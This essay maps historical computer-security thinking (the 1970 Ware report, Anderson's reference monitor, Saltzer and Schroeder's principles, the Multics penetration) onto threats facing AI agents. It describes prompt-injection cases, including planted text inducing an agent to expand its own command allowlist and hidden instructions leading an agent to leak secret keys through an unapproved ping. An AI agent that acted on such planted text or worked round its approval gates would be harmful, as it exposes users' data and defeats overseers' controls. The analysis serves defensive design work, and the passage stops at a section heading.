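# What the shift to shared and networked computers teaches about classifying threats to AI agents

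## From isolated computers to AI agents: the background

Computer security is the work of controlling who can read, change or interrupt what a computer holds and does. In the 1950s, a locked door provided most of that control. Between the early 1960s and the late 1990s, people began to share computers and connect them to networks, and the web opened those networks to the general public. At each step, engineers had to work out which known threats still applied and what new ones they faced.

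The spread of AI agents raises the same question. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing and calling tools, such as a browser, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or an email account. Some of what can go wrong with an agent is an ordinary software problem, such as a faulty login check, and some has no obvious precedent. The distinction matters because a threat that older systems faced may already have a tested defence, while one without precedent may need research before anyone can build a defence. A taxonomy is a scheme that sorts threats, flaws or incidents into defined classes, and the earlier transitions left a long record of how taxonomies fare when the underlying technology changes.

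### Who could reach the machine

Computers in the 1950s usually used batch processing. Programmers handed in jobs on cards or tape, operators ran them one after another, and the printouts came back hours or days later. Only the operators, the maintenance engineers and anyone else with a key could touch the machine. Between jobs, the staff could clear the memory and lock away sensitive tapes, so isolation could serve as what the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) described as the traditional basis of computer security. Even so, a batch job might print the remains of someone else's data from a partly reused tape, as Ware (1967) pointed out in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*.

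MIT had a prototype of its Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS) running by November 1961. It was an early resource-sharing system, meaning a computer whose memory, processor and files serve several users or jobs at once, often through remote terminals. The processor gave each user a short slice of time in turn, switching quickly enough that each seemed to have the whole machine. Time-sharing meant that other users, whose programs and files sat alongside one's own, could now reach the machine, as could anyone with access to a terminal or the line connecting it to the computer.

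*Password Security* (Morris and Thompson, 1979) describes an early accident on CTSS that involved no intruder. One administrator was editing the password file while another was editing the daily greeting. A design error swapped their temporary files, and for a time everyone who logged in received a printout of the users' passwords.

Networks let people reach a computer from other computers. The ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Defense Department, linked its first hosts (computers attached to a network) in 1969. By the end of 1973 it also had the TIP, a device that let anyone with a terminal and a telephone dial into the network. Metcalfe (1973), in *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care*, complained that the TIP required no identification and that its telephone numbers were posted like graffiti. People with no account on any machine could therefore try to reach a host.

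The number of Internet hosts then grew very fast. Lottor (1992), in *Internet Growth (1981-1991)*, counted 213 in August 1981, 56,000 in October 1988 and 727,000 in January 1992. These are rough measures of reach. Lottor treated the later figures as minimums because some sites refused the survey program. A listed host might also have been behind a mail gateway that blocked direct access. A Williams College lecture slide, *Internet Growth*, gives 1.2 million hosts in 1993 and 16.1 million in 1997.

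The web opened computers to the public. *The World Wide Web Security FAQ*, a guide from the 1990s, compared installing a web server to opening a window through which the whole Internet could look. The web also led users to fetch material from strangers, which matters more for what follows. *The World Wide Web*, a 1996 bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, warned that browsers would download and run small programs, called applets, from the pages people visited. An applet could make the reader's browser send email of the applet author's choosing. A page's author could therefore act on a reader's machine without logging in to it, because the reader only had to open the page.

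### One email, step by step

An agent also reads material from strangers and acts on a user's behalf. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model calling tools in a loop. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that carries out the calls the model writes and returns the results. Suppose a user asks an agent to answer Priya's email about which train arrives before noon.

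1. The scaffold gives the model the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and a description of each tool. Outside text can enter even here, since the descriptions may come from other companies through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI models to external tools and data.
2. The model calls the mail tool, and Priya's message comes back. Outside text enters.
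3. The model writes a timetable query. An action leaves: the query goes to somebody else's server, along with any words the model has copied into it from the mailbox.
4. The timetable page comes back. Outside text enters again, now from whoever controls the page.
5. The model writes a reply and calls the send tool. An action leaves, and nobody can recall it.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop more finely, into perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection, though simple agents skip some of these stages. Priya's message arrives at the observation stage, and the reply leaves at the execution stage. The survey also notes that many agents keep a memory between sessions, so a sentence from today's message could still influence the agent next week.

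The user's request and Priya's message both reach the model as text. This makes prompt injection possible, where someone places text in material an AI model reads and the model treats it as an instruction. An instruction on the timetable page to forward the whole mailbox would be a clear case. But if Priya writes "please copy in Sam", a helpful assistant might well do it. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that an agent often has to pick up new instructions as it works, for example from tool documentation, and that whether an instruction is useful or harmful depends on where it came from and how much it changes the task.

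### Threat, vulnerability, attack

Security has three conventional aims. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read information, integrity means that only the right people can change it, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. An agent breaks confidentiality if it forwards the mailbox, integrity if it deletes Priya's message, and availability if it repeats a call until the mail provider suspends the account.

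NIST's glossary defines a *threat* as any circumstance or event with the potential to do harm through an information system. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit or trigger by accident, and one of the definitions NIST collects ties it to a violation of the system's security policy. The Election Assistance Commission's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2017), a US government glossary, defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorized access or to compromise one of the three aims.

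Threats and attacks are different but easily confused. The Internet's security glossary, in an extract that InterPARES Trust reproduces, counts human error and equipment failure as threats alongside intelligent enemies. The CTSS password printout was a threat that materialized without an attack. The same can happen with agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) seeks help with risks that include models acting against confidentiality, integrity or availability even though nobody has tampered with them.

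Most of the remaining terms are decades old, and the train example fits all of them.

| Term | Meaning | In the train example |
|---|---|---|
| Security policy | The statement of which actions and flows of information the owner allows | The agent may read Priya's message, query a timetable and answer Priya |
| Trusted computing base | The parts of a system that must work correctly for its security policy to hold | The operating system, the scaffold and, if nothing else checks its calls, the model |
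| Reference monitor | A component that checks every access request against the policy and that nobody can bypass or alter | A gate in front of the mail tool that refuses any recipient except Priya |
| Least privilege | The principle that a program or user gets only the permissions its task requires | No permission to delete mail |
| Complete mediation | The principle that the system checks every access, every time | The gate examines the tenth outgoing message as carefully as the first |
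| Confused deputy | A program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it for them | The agent sends out a private file because of a sentence on the timetable page |

### Inherited, amplified, new

Labeling a threat starts with choosing a "before" and an "after" and describing the threat's mechanism: who does what, to which weakness, and with what result. The next step is to take away whatever the newer technology added.

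- If the threat can no longer occur, it is new.
- If it can still occur, but its reach, speed, success rate or number of possible attackers has grown, it is amplified.
- If it can still occur and none of those has grown, it is inherited.

Password guessing is a good test case. Before the computer is networked, its only terminal is in the computer room. People choose passwords they can remember, and the computer accepts anyone who types the right one. To exploit this, a person has to get into the room and type guesses by hand while colleagues walk past.

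Once the same computer was on the ARPANET, people could use it remotely. Metcalfe found that sites accustomed to physical limits on access had not prepared for this. People were still choosing passwords such as their first names, their initials, the host's name spelled backwards, or a run of neighbouring keys like ZXCVBNM. Two high-school students in Los Angeles had obtained one system's administrator password. Metcalfe does not record how, so the episode is evidence about who could now reach such a system, but not about password guessing.

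Guessing passwords over a network is an amplified threat rather than a new one, because guessing also works without a network. The network does not make passwords weaker, but it lets many more people try them. A guesser once needed a key to the computer room, but now needs only a telephone and can try unseen.

Faster processors also sped up attacks. Morris and Thompson examined 3,289 passwords that users had chosen freely and found that 86 percent were very short, were simple strings of letters, or appeared in dictionaries or lists of names. Their PDP-11/70 minicomputer could test a guess in 1.25 milliseconds, so it could try a 250,000-word dictionary in about five minutes. A person typing one guess every five seconds would need two weeks without stopping. This kind of search requires a copy of the encrypted password file, and its speed comes from the processor, so it would be wrong to credit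 the network with all of the increase in speed. This mistake is easy to make when several technologies improve at once.

The same computer illustrates the other two labels, inherited and new. If its password file stores passwords in plain text, anyone who gets hold of a backup tape can read them, with or without a network, so that threat is inherited. Intercepting a password on the line from a distant terminal is a new threat compared with those facing a computer in a locked room, which has no such line, but it is an ordinary wiretap compared with those facing the telephone system. A label is therefore meaningful only when the earlier system used for comparison is specified.

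Whether a threat counts as new also depends on how closely one describes its mechanism. "Someone tricks a subordinate into misusing authority" covers both a forged letter to a bank clerk and an injected email. No threat is new if described that generally, while a fully detailed description makes every threat new. A workable tie-breaker is to look at the defences that remove the weakness itself. A long random password defeats someone guessing in the room and someone guessing over the telephone, so the mechanism is the same. A locked door leaves the weakness in place and only limits who can try to exploit it, and defences of that kind are the ones that amplification defeats.

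People have done this sorting, loosely, at each transition. The Defense Science Board wrote in 1970 that the basic problems were not new, though resource-sharing had added complexities. In a 1996 bulletin, NIST judged that most threats to web readers were old ones that the web had made more hazardous, or amplified. In 2026 NIST separated the risks that agents share with other software from the novel ones that come from the model, and Shahriar and colleagues sort attacks on agents into carried-over, amplified and agent-specific groups. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reviewed the replies to NIST's request and found wide agreement that agents bring novel threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. This agreement records what informed people expect, but it is general enough to fit almost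 any outcome, so useful classification has to be done case by case.

### Arguing from one history

A historical case can show that a kind of threat survived a change of technology at least once. It can also reveal an unstated assumption behind a defence, such as the assumption behind password habits that the computer was in a locked room. It cannot show how often threats survive such changes or when one will do so again. There are three reasons not to draw stronger conclusions.

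Incidents that look alike may have different mechanisms in agents and in older systems. Christodorescu and colleagues list four ways agents differ from the systems for which older security principles were developed. First, a conventional trusted computing base behaves predictably, but a model in that role behaves only probabilistically. If a model-based check stops 99 percent of forbidden requests, an attacker with a hundred independent tries has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. Second, the security policy depends on the task the user has just typed, so no developer could have written it in advance. Third, there is often no clear boundary at which to enforce the policy, because a browser agent, for example, may act through raw clicks and keystrokes. Fourth, an agent's job includes following instructions it finds as it works. If an old defence relied on a property that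 agents lack, the comparison between the two fails at that point.

Hindsight distorts the choice of cases. Metcalfe's memo is still read partly because later events confirmed it, while few people now read the warnings from the same years that did not come true. Favoring documents written before the outcome was known, and looking for predictions that failed, partly corrects this bias.

Finally, the shift to shared and networked computing happened only once, and its episodes are not independent. James Anderson and Jerome Saltzer, whose work in the early 1970s shaped much of the vocabulary in the table above, both sat on the Defense Science Board's technical panel. A principle that appears in five places in this history may therefore be one idea that a small group of colleagues carried from project to project, rather than one confirmed five times.

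## The Ware report and the loss of physical isolation, 1967 to 1970

Willis Ware, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, chaired a session on security and privacy at a computer conference in Atlantic City in April 1967. He told the audience that the speakers would assume that spying on shared computers was a problem, "at least in principle if not in fact", rather than debate whether it was really happening. Ware worked mainly from a diagram of a typical shared system, listing how information might get out at each part. His list is useful for studying classification because he drew it up before there were many recorded incidents to base it on.

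The US Defense Department had a more immediate problem in 1967. Government installations were buying more and more resource-sharing systems, but the department's security directives prohibited their operation. A group of security administrators asked for action in a position paper, and that autumn ARPA, the department's research agency, assembled a task force under the Defense Science Board. Ware chaired it, and its members came from the intelligence agencies, universities and computer companies. Its 1970 report, often called the Ware report, contained only information available in a good technical library, but the department classified it because readers might mistake it for official policy. Until 1975, few people outside defense agencies and their contractors could read it.

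### What the locked room had done

A simple batch machine did not need to keep track of whose job was whose, because the staff could clear it between jobs. The Defense Science Board task force gave this as the reason nobody had urgently needed a better solution.

Remote terminals let people use the machine without entering the room, and because jobs ran simultaneously, staff could no longer clear the machine between them. The aim was still to give each person access only to what they needed. A guard had once done this by turning away anyone without the right clearance. Now people with different clearances, or none, would be using the machine at once, so the machine had to tell them apart and enforce the restrictions itself.

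Isolation therefore moved inside the computer. The task force recommended circuits that confine each program to its own region of memory, and a processor with two operating states. Users' programs would run in one state, where instructions that control input, output or the protections themselves do not work. Only the supervisor, the core of the operating system, could use the other. At MIT, engineers were building a time-sharing system called Multics. Glaser explained in *A brief description of privacy measures in the Multics operating system* that every file carried a list of its authorized users and what each could do with it.

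Protecting data sent over a distance was harder. Petersen and Turn (1967), in *System Implications of Information Privacy*, concluded that nobody could physically secure a communication link, and that encryption was the only broadly effective answer to wiretapping. All these measures replaced protection that walls had provided, but engineers had to design each one and could get it wrong.

### How information could get out

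The Defense Science Board task force sorted vulnerabilities into three classes. Accidental disclosure happens when equipment, software or staff fail and expose information, for example by mixing one user's data with another's. Deliberate penetration is a covert attempt to obtain information, to turn the system to the attacker's advantage, or to make it unusable for its legitimate users. Physical attack is open assault, such as by a mob, and the task force left it out of the study.

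Deliberate penetration has an active and a passive form, and here the task force drew largely on Petersen and Turn. Passive subversion is listening without interfering, either by tapping a line or by picking up the radio energy that fast circuits give off. Active infiltration includes several quite different methods:

- A legitimate user goes beyond their authorization. If four-digit codes protect the files, for instance, the user can try numbers until one opens something.
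- A programmer leaves a trap door, an entry point that bypasses the controls. Some trap doors are deliberate conveniences that the programmer means to close later, and others are loopholes nobody noticed.
- Someone connects an unauthorized terminal to the line. When the real user signs off, the intruder intercepts the signal, cancels it and carries on in that user's name.
- A spy on the staff steals tapes, creates trap doors or simply learns how the place works.

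A second classification sorted leakage points by location into five groups: the physical surroundings, the hardware, the software, the communication links, and the organization's people and procedures. These groups make a good checklist, since a designer can ask what protects each one, but they are less suited to sorting incidents. The task force warned that almost any deliberate attack would combine several weaknesses, and that a hardware fault could cause a software leak. In 1967, Ware had already described an attack that belongs to at least three of the five groups. A maintenance engineer diagnosing a fault might learn how the software protections worked, then rewire the machine so that instructions seemed to behave normally while bypassing those protections.

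Neither classification separates old threats from new ones. The labels below separate them based on a comparison between a shared machine with remote terminals and a batch machine in a locked room.

| Threat | Class in the 1970 report | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's leftover data reaches another | Accidental disclosure | Amplified | Reused tapes could already cause this, but now several users' data share the memory |
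| A user tries codes until a file opens | Active infiltration | New | When staff locked each job's tapes away, users had no common store to search |
| Someone exploits a trap door | Active infiltration | Amplified | Batch software could contain one, but now a remote user can go through it while other people's files are online |
| An intruder takes over a terminal session | Active infiltration | New | The attack needs a line and a session |
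| A disloyal operator or engineer rigs the machine | Active infiltration | Inherited | These people already had access, and a rigged batch machine could copy every job in turn |
| Someone taps the line to a terminal | Passive subversion | New | The locked room had no such line |
| Someone picks up the equipment's radio energy | Passive subversion | Amplified | Equipment now stands in many places instead of one |
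| A program takes over the system and shuts others out | Active infiltration | Amplified | A bad batch job could hold up the queue, but now one remote user can stop everyone at once |
| A mob storms the machine room | Physical attack | Inherited | Sharing the computer does not make the room easier to storm |

The task force would have disputed the label "amplified" for radio emanations. It wrote that existing regulations covered them and that modern computers raised no new aspects of the problem. Yet it also noted that staff could shield a wholly isolated system, while comprehensive shielding of scattered equipment was more difficult and expensive. The threat counts as amplified because the same mechanism could now operate in places that the old defence did not cover.

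### Four kinds of user

A shared system was harder to protect when its users could make it do more. The Defense Science Board task force distinguished four types of system, in order of increasing user capability.

1. In a file-query system, users choose from a fixed set of programs that they cannot alter. They can supply parameters and run several programs in sequence.
2. In an interpretive system, users write programs, but an interpreter stands between them and the processor and carries out only the operations it recognizes.
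3. In a compiler system, users write in a few approved languages. Compilers that the operators have checked translate the programs into machine instructions.
4. In a full programming system, users can write in any language, including the machine's own, and can invent new languages and install compilers for them.

The difficulty rises because operators can inspect less and less in advance. The operators of a file-query system can examine every program that will run on it. Operators of a compiler system cannot, but they can examine the compilers and so limit what users' programs can do. With full programming, they lose even that control. The task force was especially worried about assembly language, a notation very close to the machine's own instructions. A user could write a sequence that looked safe but built other instructions as it ran, and those could bypass the controls. For the three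 lower types, whether special hardware was needed to keep users apart depended partly on the software. The task force made such hardware mandatory for full programming.

Greater capability also makes honest mistakes harder to tell from attacks. A programmer who is debugging will set off the same alarms as someone probing the defences, and a spy could pass off probing as debugging. One suggestion was to make the user wait a minute after each violation, or ten seconds if the security officer had confirmed that the user was debugging, with longer delays for repeated violations.

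Turn and Ware (1976) came to the same view of capability six years later in *Privacy and Security Issues in Information Systems*. They wrote that a remotely accessible system offered more opportunities for penetration if it accepted users' own assembly-language programs than if it limited users to fixed transactions.

### Closed and open environments

The Defense Science Board task force's main conclusion was that the technology of 1970 could provide a secure system in a closed environment but not in an open one. In a closed environment, every user has a clearance and works at a physically protected terminal, connected to the computer by protected lines. An open environment also includes users without clearance, who work at unprotected terminals on unprotected lines.

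Its reasons were mostly about software. Nobody could verify that a large program was free of errors, and large programs kept changing. Methods for certifying a system were immature, and engineers did not fully understand how systems failed. These problems existed in closed environments too, but the consequences there were milder. The task force compared showing a cleared user the wrong file to a cleared person coming across a classified document they were not authorized to read. Ware had pointed out in 1967 that users of a classified system were under discipline and had a duty to report such an accident, so a designer could count their behaviour as part of the protection. Users of a commercial network might answer to no common authority.

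So the finding about closed environments was partly about the people who used them. Later evidence supports this reading. According to Turn and Ware, security tests had shown by 1976 that no existing resource-sharing system could withstand sustained attempts to penetrate it. This bears out the pessimism about open environments. It also casts doubt on the task force's claim that a closed system could acceptably resist subversion from inside, because a cleared user who turned hostile would have faced much the same software.

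The practical advice for installations that had to serve both populations was to restore isolation with a timetable. The computer would handle classified work for a period and then switch to open use. Before the switch, staff would disconnect or erase the discs, load a fresh copy of the supervisor, run blank paper through the printers and remove their ribbons, which might hold legible impressions. Using two separate machines might be even cheaper. The U.S. Air Force later commissioned a planning study for a system that could hold several levels of classified information in open use, which the task force had thought infeasible.

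### An agent on the 1970 scale

AI agents vary in capability much as the four types of system did. An agent that can only look up trains and answer one correspondent is close to a file-query system. An agent with a shell can write a program, install its dependencies and run it, so it belongs with the most capable of the four types.

The agent's environment depends on whose text it reads. The Defense Science Board task force defined a user as anyone who interacts directly with the system by putting information in or taking information out, and it counted both programs and data as information. In the train example, Priya, whose email the agent answers, and whoever runs the timetable site both put information in. If they count as users, they lack clearance and work at terminals that nobody responsible for the agent protects. An agent with a shell and an inbox would then combine full programming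 with an open environment, the hardest case on both of the task force's scales.

The comparison holds well for capability. Designers cannot list in advance everything a shell will do, whether a person or a model is typing. Even an agent with a few harmless tools can combine them in harmful ways, and the task force reported that users of shared systems regularly chained actions with results the designers had not foreseen. The advice about timetables also applies to agents, since an agent can read strangers' mail in one session, without access to private files, and do sensitive work in another. Its operator would have to clear its memory between sessions, because a sentence from a stranger's message can remain in memory like data on a reused tape.

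The comparison is weaker on what the outsider can do. A 1970 processor executed a programmer's instructions exactly, whereas the model might act on Priya's message, ignore it or misread it. She has some chance of influencing a system with full programming capability, but she doesn't have that capability herself. A designer cannot safely assume she will fail, so the agent's permissions remain the only firm limit on the damage.

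The comparison with AI agents fails completely for the mechanism that keeps users apart. On a shared computer, bounds registers kept one user's program out of another's memory. An agent's model receives its owner's request and a stranger's message together as text, and no circuit stops one from affecting how the model treats the other. The task force also required, at a minimum, that the processor give a known response to every possible instruction, including undefined ones. An engineer could check this by working through the processor's instruction set, but nobody can check an agent's response to every possible email.

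Even a perfect implementation of the 1970 access rules would not prevent prompt injection. The rules protect secrecy by letting users read a file only if their clearance is at least as high as its classification and they need to know its contents. A stranger's email is unclassified, so the most privileged program on the machine may read it. This is dangerous when the program is an agent, because its safety depends on who wrote the text and how far to trust it. The task force mentioned a file's creator and the earlier files it came from, but only as background that an installation might want to record.

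The report's way of assigning responsibility does not work for agents either. The task force held an authenticated user responsible for everything done at a terminal between logging on and logging off, and wanted the system to record each user's name. If an agent sends out a private file because of an instruction on a web page, that record would name the agent's owner, who did not request the transfer, and omit whoever wrote the instruction.

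### How much of it was new

The Defense Science Board task force held that the basic problems were not new, because batch processing had already raised them, but that resource-sharing had added complexities. The covering memorandum, which Ware signed as chairman, called the problem relatively new and said that engineers had solved it only a few times. Both statements are reasonable, because what people wanted to protect, and from whom, had hardly changed, while using a program to do a guard's work and certifying that it did so properly were both new.

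The second statement is more useful to a designer. Of the nine threats in the table, four are amplified and three are new. Almost all of these seven involve people who can now reach the machine from a distance or use it at the same time as others. The two inherited threats come from people who already have physical access to the machine or are willing to break in. Calling the threats "not new" described the attackers' aims fairly but was little help in predicting which defences would keep working.

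The two documents anticipated much of what followed. In 1967 Ware expected computer networks to become international and wondered whether a foreign government might use its professionals to target a private company's network. The 1970 report gave advice that is still sound. It said that security would cost least if engineers considered it before designing the hardware and software, and that certification should include deliberate attempts to break in by competent people from outside both the design team and the operating agency. The task force also saw the danger in a system that shuts down whenever it detects trouble, since a spy who can cause errors could then shut it down at will.

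The biggest gap in the Defense Science Board's Ware report was networking. Ware (1997), in *New vistas on info-system security*, observed that the report predated local networks, small computers and the Internet, and contained little about software. In a June 2000 message about the report, he judged that its diagram of vulnerabilities had held true for quite a long time, until networking became a major thrust. The diagram shows one central computer with terminals around it. The report's procedures depend on a security officer who knows every user and every terminal, and a network of independently run machines has no such person. When Ware looked at Internet attacks in 1997, he again found them new in one sense and extensions of known problems in another.

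The list of infiltration methods omits an attack that matters more for agents, in which an authorized user innocently runs a stranger's program, which then misuses that user's authority. Prompt injection works in much the same way, with text in place of the program. Every method on the list requires the attacker to access the system personally, as a user, a programmer, an employee or someone on the communication line.

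## The reference monitor and the design principles that lasted, 1972 to 1975

The U.S. Air Force commissioned a planning study that ran from February to September 1972. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the conclusions of a ten-member panel from the National Security Agency, Case Western Reserve University and several contractors. The panel called the Defense Science Board's 1970 report a milestone. It also thought the report might have done harm, because the report's criteria were necessary but not sufficient for a secure system.

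### A hostile user with a valid account

Most of the Air Force's systems were still closed environments, where every user was cleared for the most secret material on the machine. Anderson observed that this eliminated the threat of an attack from inside only by definition. Under the plans for open use, a hostile person could log in legitimately and use a program to attack the operating system.

Manufacturers had not designed for that person. They assumed that violations would be accidents and built their controls to contain them. In the study's second volume, Anderson found that almost no system of the day offered any protection against a deliberate attempt. Every shared system had to survive its users' faulty programs, but Anderson rejected the conclusion that this made such systems secure. An attacker looks for flaws in the operating system that a faulty program would hit only by chance.

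The Air Force could not make its systems secure by testing them either. "Tiger teams", groups that tried to break into systems to expose their weaknesses, had succeeded every time the panel knew of. A failed attempt would have proved little, because the result depended on the team's skill. Repairing the holes that one team found also gave no assurance that it hadn't missed others.

The malicious user, which the panel called a new type of threat, was an amplified form of one that existed on a batch machine in a locked room. A programmer could already hide hostile instructions in a batch job, but a shared machine also held other people's secrets while those instructions ran.

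### One file request, step by step

Anderson's panel proposed starting from a model simple enough to prove secure and building the operating system around it. The most promising candidate was the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of permitted references. The list can be drawn as a grid called the access matrix, with a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file or a printer. Each cell records what one subject may do to one object.

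Suppose Lee, a supply clerk, runs a borrowed program that tries to change a file named STOCK. Lee has permission to read this file but not to write to it.

1. The program cannot operate the disc itself, so it issues a request that names STOCK and asks to write.
2. The request goes to the reference validation mechanism, Anderson's term for the hardware and software that put the reference monitor into practice.
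3. The mechanism establishes who is asking. The program is running for Lee, who has logged in, so Lee's row applies, whoever wrote the program.
4. In the cell for Lee and STOCK, the mechanism finds "read" and nothing else.
5. The mechanism refuses the request, and the file stays as it was.

If the program had requested read access to STOCK, the mechanism could have issued a descriptor, a protected record of where the data is and what the program may do with it. The processor would then check each later reference against the descriptor, which is much faster than checking the grid again.

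Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since a program that could rewrite Lee's row would make the check useless. It must always be invoked. Any program exempt from checking becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the other requirements too. The mechanism must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works.

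The panel applied these requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which was a kind of reference monitoring. But programs called the supervisor to read or write files, and most of the supervisor ran with those checks suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. The supervisor itself did not meet the requirements for a monitor either. With its supporting software, it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and several successful penetrations had already shown that it was not tamper-proof.

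The reference monitor assumes that the system has identified Lee correctly, that nobody has interfered with the communication lines and that the hardware works. It also assumes that somebody has filled in the grid. Anderson assigned this job to "an external authority", which was reasonable for an air force with clearances and security officers but becomes a problem with agents.

Lee could still lose data, too. If the borrowed program's author wants a copy of STOCK, the program can read the file with Lee's permission and write the contents somewhere the author can reach, and every request it makes may be legitimate.

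### Eight principles from experience

While Anderson's study described a mechanism, Jerome Saltzer, an engineer on MIT's Multics system, was collecting more general advice. According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer listed five principles in a 1974 article on Multics and expanded the article the next year with Michael Schroeder. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) offered eight principles as a substitute for a complete method of building large systems without security flaws, since no such method existed.

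| Principle | What the designer should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protection mechanism small and simple | One short routine opens every file, so an inspector has one routine to read |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless someone has granted it | Nobody else can read a new file until its owner names them |
| Complete mediation | Check every access, every time | A user who lost permission at noon cannot reopen the file at one o'clock |
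| Open design | Rely on secret keys, never on a secret design | Anyone may study the login program, because only the passwords are secret |
| Separation of privilege | Require two independent keys for important actions | Two officers must approve a large payment |
| Least privilege | Grant only the permissions a task requires | The printing program can read the print queue but not the mail |
| Least common mechanism | Minimize the machinery that users share | Two editing sessions use separate temporary files, which would have prevented the CTSS password printout |
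| Psychological acceptability | Make correct use easy | Making a file private takes one obvious command |

Complete mediation and economy of mechanism restate two of Anderson's requirements, that the monitor is always invoked and that it is small. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that these two principles had "failed to thrive", while least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice.

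### What happened to Multics

Multics was the obvious system to test this on, because its engineers had cared about protection from the start. The Air Force was considering it for a Pentagon computing centre that would serve users with Secret and Top Secret clearances together. Paul Karger and Roger Schell, the officer who had managed Anderson's study, led the attack on Multics between March 1972 and June 1973. In June 1974 they reported in *Multics Security Evaluation* that they had broken in.

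One attack used the supervisor. A user's program could give the supervisor an address and ask it to store a result there. Because the supervisor could write almost anywhere, it first had to confirm that the user had the right to write to that address. On the older machine, the Honeywell 645, software made this check, and the team found a way around it. Another flaw was in the processor, which skipped the access check when a particular instruction was used in one way. Both flaws were failures of complete mediation, a principle the system's designers believed in. The newer Honeywell 6180 moved the address check into hardware.

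The team also studied trap doors. A trap door planted in an operating system's machine instructions is lost when engineers next translate the system from its readable source code. Karger and Schell described how to avoid this by planting the trap door in the compiler, the program that does the translating. The altered compiler would put the trap door back each time, even if the engineers recompiled the entire system, and nothing in the operating system's source code would reveal it.

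They concluded that Multics was not secure enough for open use, where some users might be hostile, but was considerably better designed than its contemporaries. With improvements, it could serve a fairly benign population of cleared users. *Lessons for information security from Multics* (2007), a note by someone who worked on the later repairs, credits the attacks with prompting the project that strengthened the system.

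In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) considered the individual flaws much less important than the demonstration that malicious software could subvert the protection mechanism itself. They found few, if any, fundamentally new vulnerabilities in the intervening decades, yet most products of the time lacked many of the security techniques that Multics had used. They were judging the influence of their own work, so some disappointment is to be expected. Their finding about vulnerabilities also concerns kinds of flaw, not how many people could exploit them, and the Internet had increased that number enormously by 2002.

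The most useful example in the retrospective is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data and overwrites what comes next. *Thirty Years Later* explains that these errors were rare in Multics because its engineers wrote it mainly in PL/I, a language in which a programmer would have to work hard to make one. Much of the software that came later was written in C, where the error is easy to make. The threat therefore returned when the next generation of engineers chose different tools, which shows that a new technology may not include a defence that is already known.

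### Eleven attacks on agents

Christodorescu and colleagues tested the old principles on agents by taking eleven attacks on commercial products and marking which principles each one violated. The current version of their table is in the group's later paper, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). The table includes Devin, Cursor, Claude Code and Amp, which are tools that write software. It also includes the attack techniques Terminal DiLLMa, which targets command-line tools, and AI ClickFix, which targets agents that operate a whole computer.

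| Principle | Attacks that violated it | Targets or techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | All |
| Least privilege | 6 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, Devin (twice), Cursor, Claude Code, AI ClickFix |
| Complete mediation | 3 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, DeepSeek, Terminal DiLLMa |
| Tamper resistance of the trusted computing base | 2 | ChatGPT's long-term memory, Amp |
| Allowing for human weakness | 2 | ChatGPT Operator, AI ClickFix |

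The table has 24 marks, but the written descriptions of the attacks give 26. The descriptions add least privilege to the ChatGPT memory attack, add complete mediation and tamper resistance to the Cursor attack, and leave out human weakness for ChatGPT Operator. The order of the principles hardly changes, but the disagreement shows that assigning a principle to an attack involves judgement.

The attack on Amp resembles one that worried Anderson's panel, in which a hostile user modifies the operating system to suspend its controls. Amp kept a settings file that listed the commands it could run without asking. An attacker planted text that induced the agent to add commands to that list, and the agent then ran them on the developer's machine. A reference monitor that the subject can edit fails the tamper-proof requirement, whether the subject is a programmer or a model. The remedy, as old as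 the problem, is to deny the agent permission to write to the file.

Claude Code's failure was less simple, because the product did have a gate. It asked for human approval before running many of the shell commands that could send data to unknown places, but it allowed `ping`, a command that tests whether another computer is reachable, without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and then ping an address that contained them. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server. The gate worked as its designers had specified, but they had put the wrong entry for `ping` in the grid.

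All eleven attacks in the table violated secure information flow, the principle that sensitive information must not reach untrusted places, which the paper also applies to untrusted instructions reaching the agent. This is the table's most striking figure but its least informative, because an attack that begins with planted text and ends with stolen data or a hijacked machine violates the principle almost by definition. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher and co-author of the group's earlier paper, reported ten of the eleven attacks, so the totals partly reflect one person's specialty. A designer can't use them to judge how common each kind of failure is.

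The assignments were also made after the event, when nearly any failure can be matched to some principle. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the same kind of explanation for the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face. Its more modest claim, which is convincing for Amp, is that the principles could have prevented the attacks if designers had managed to apply them.

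It is harder to accept for information flow, which is missing from the eight principles of 1975. Saltzer and Schroeder knew the problem, and their glossary defines confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that the program cannot release it, which is what Lee needed. The usual method is to attach labels to data, such as "secret" or "from a stranger", and to update them as the data moves through a program. A language model mixes everything it reads, so the only safe assumption at present is that each output carries the labels of all the inputs. Before long every sentence the agent writes counts as both secret and untrusted, and the labels no longer help in deciding what to allow.

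### A policy for one GitLab comment

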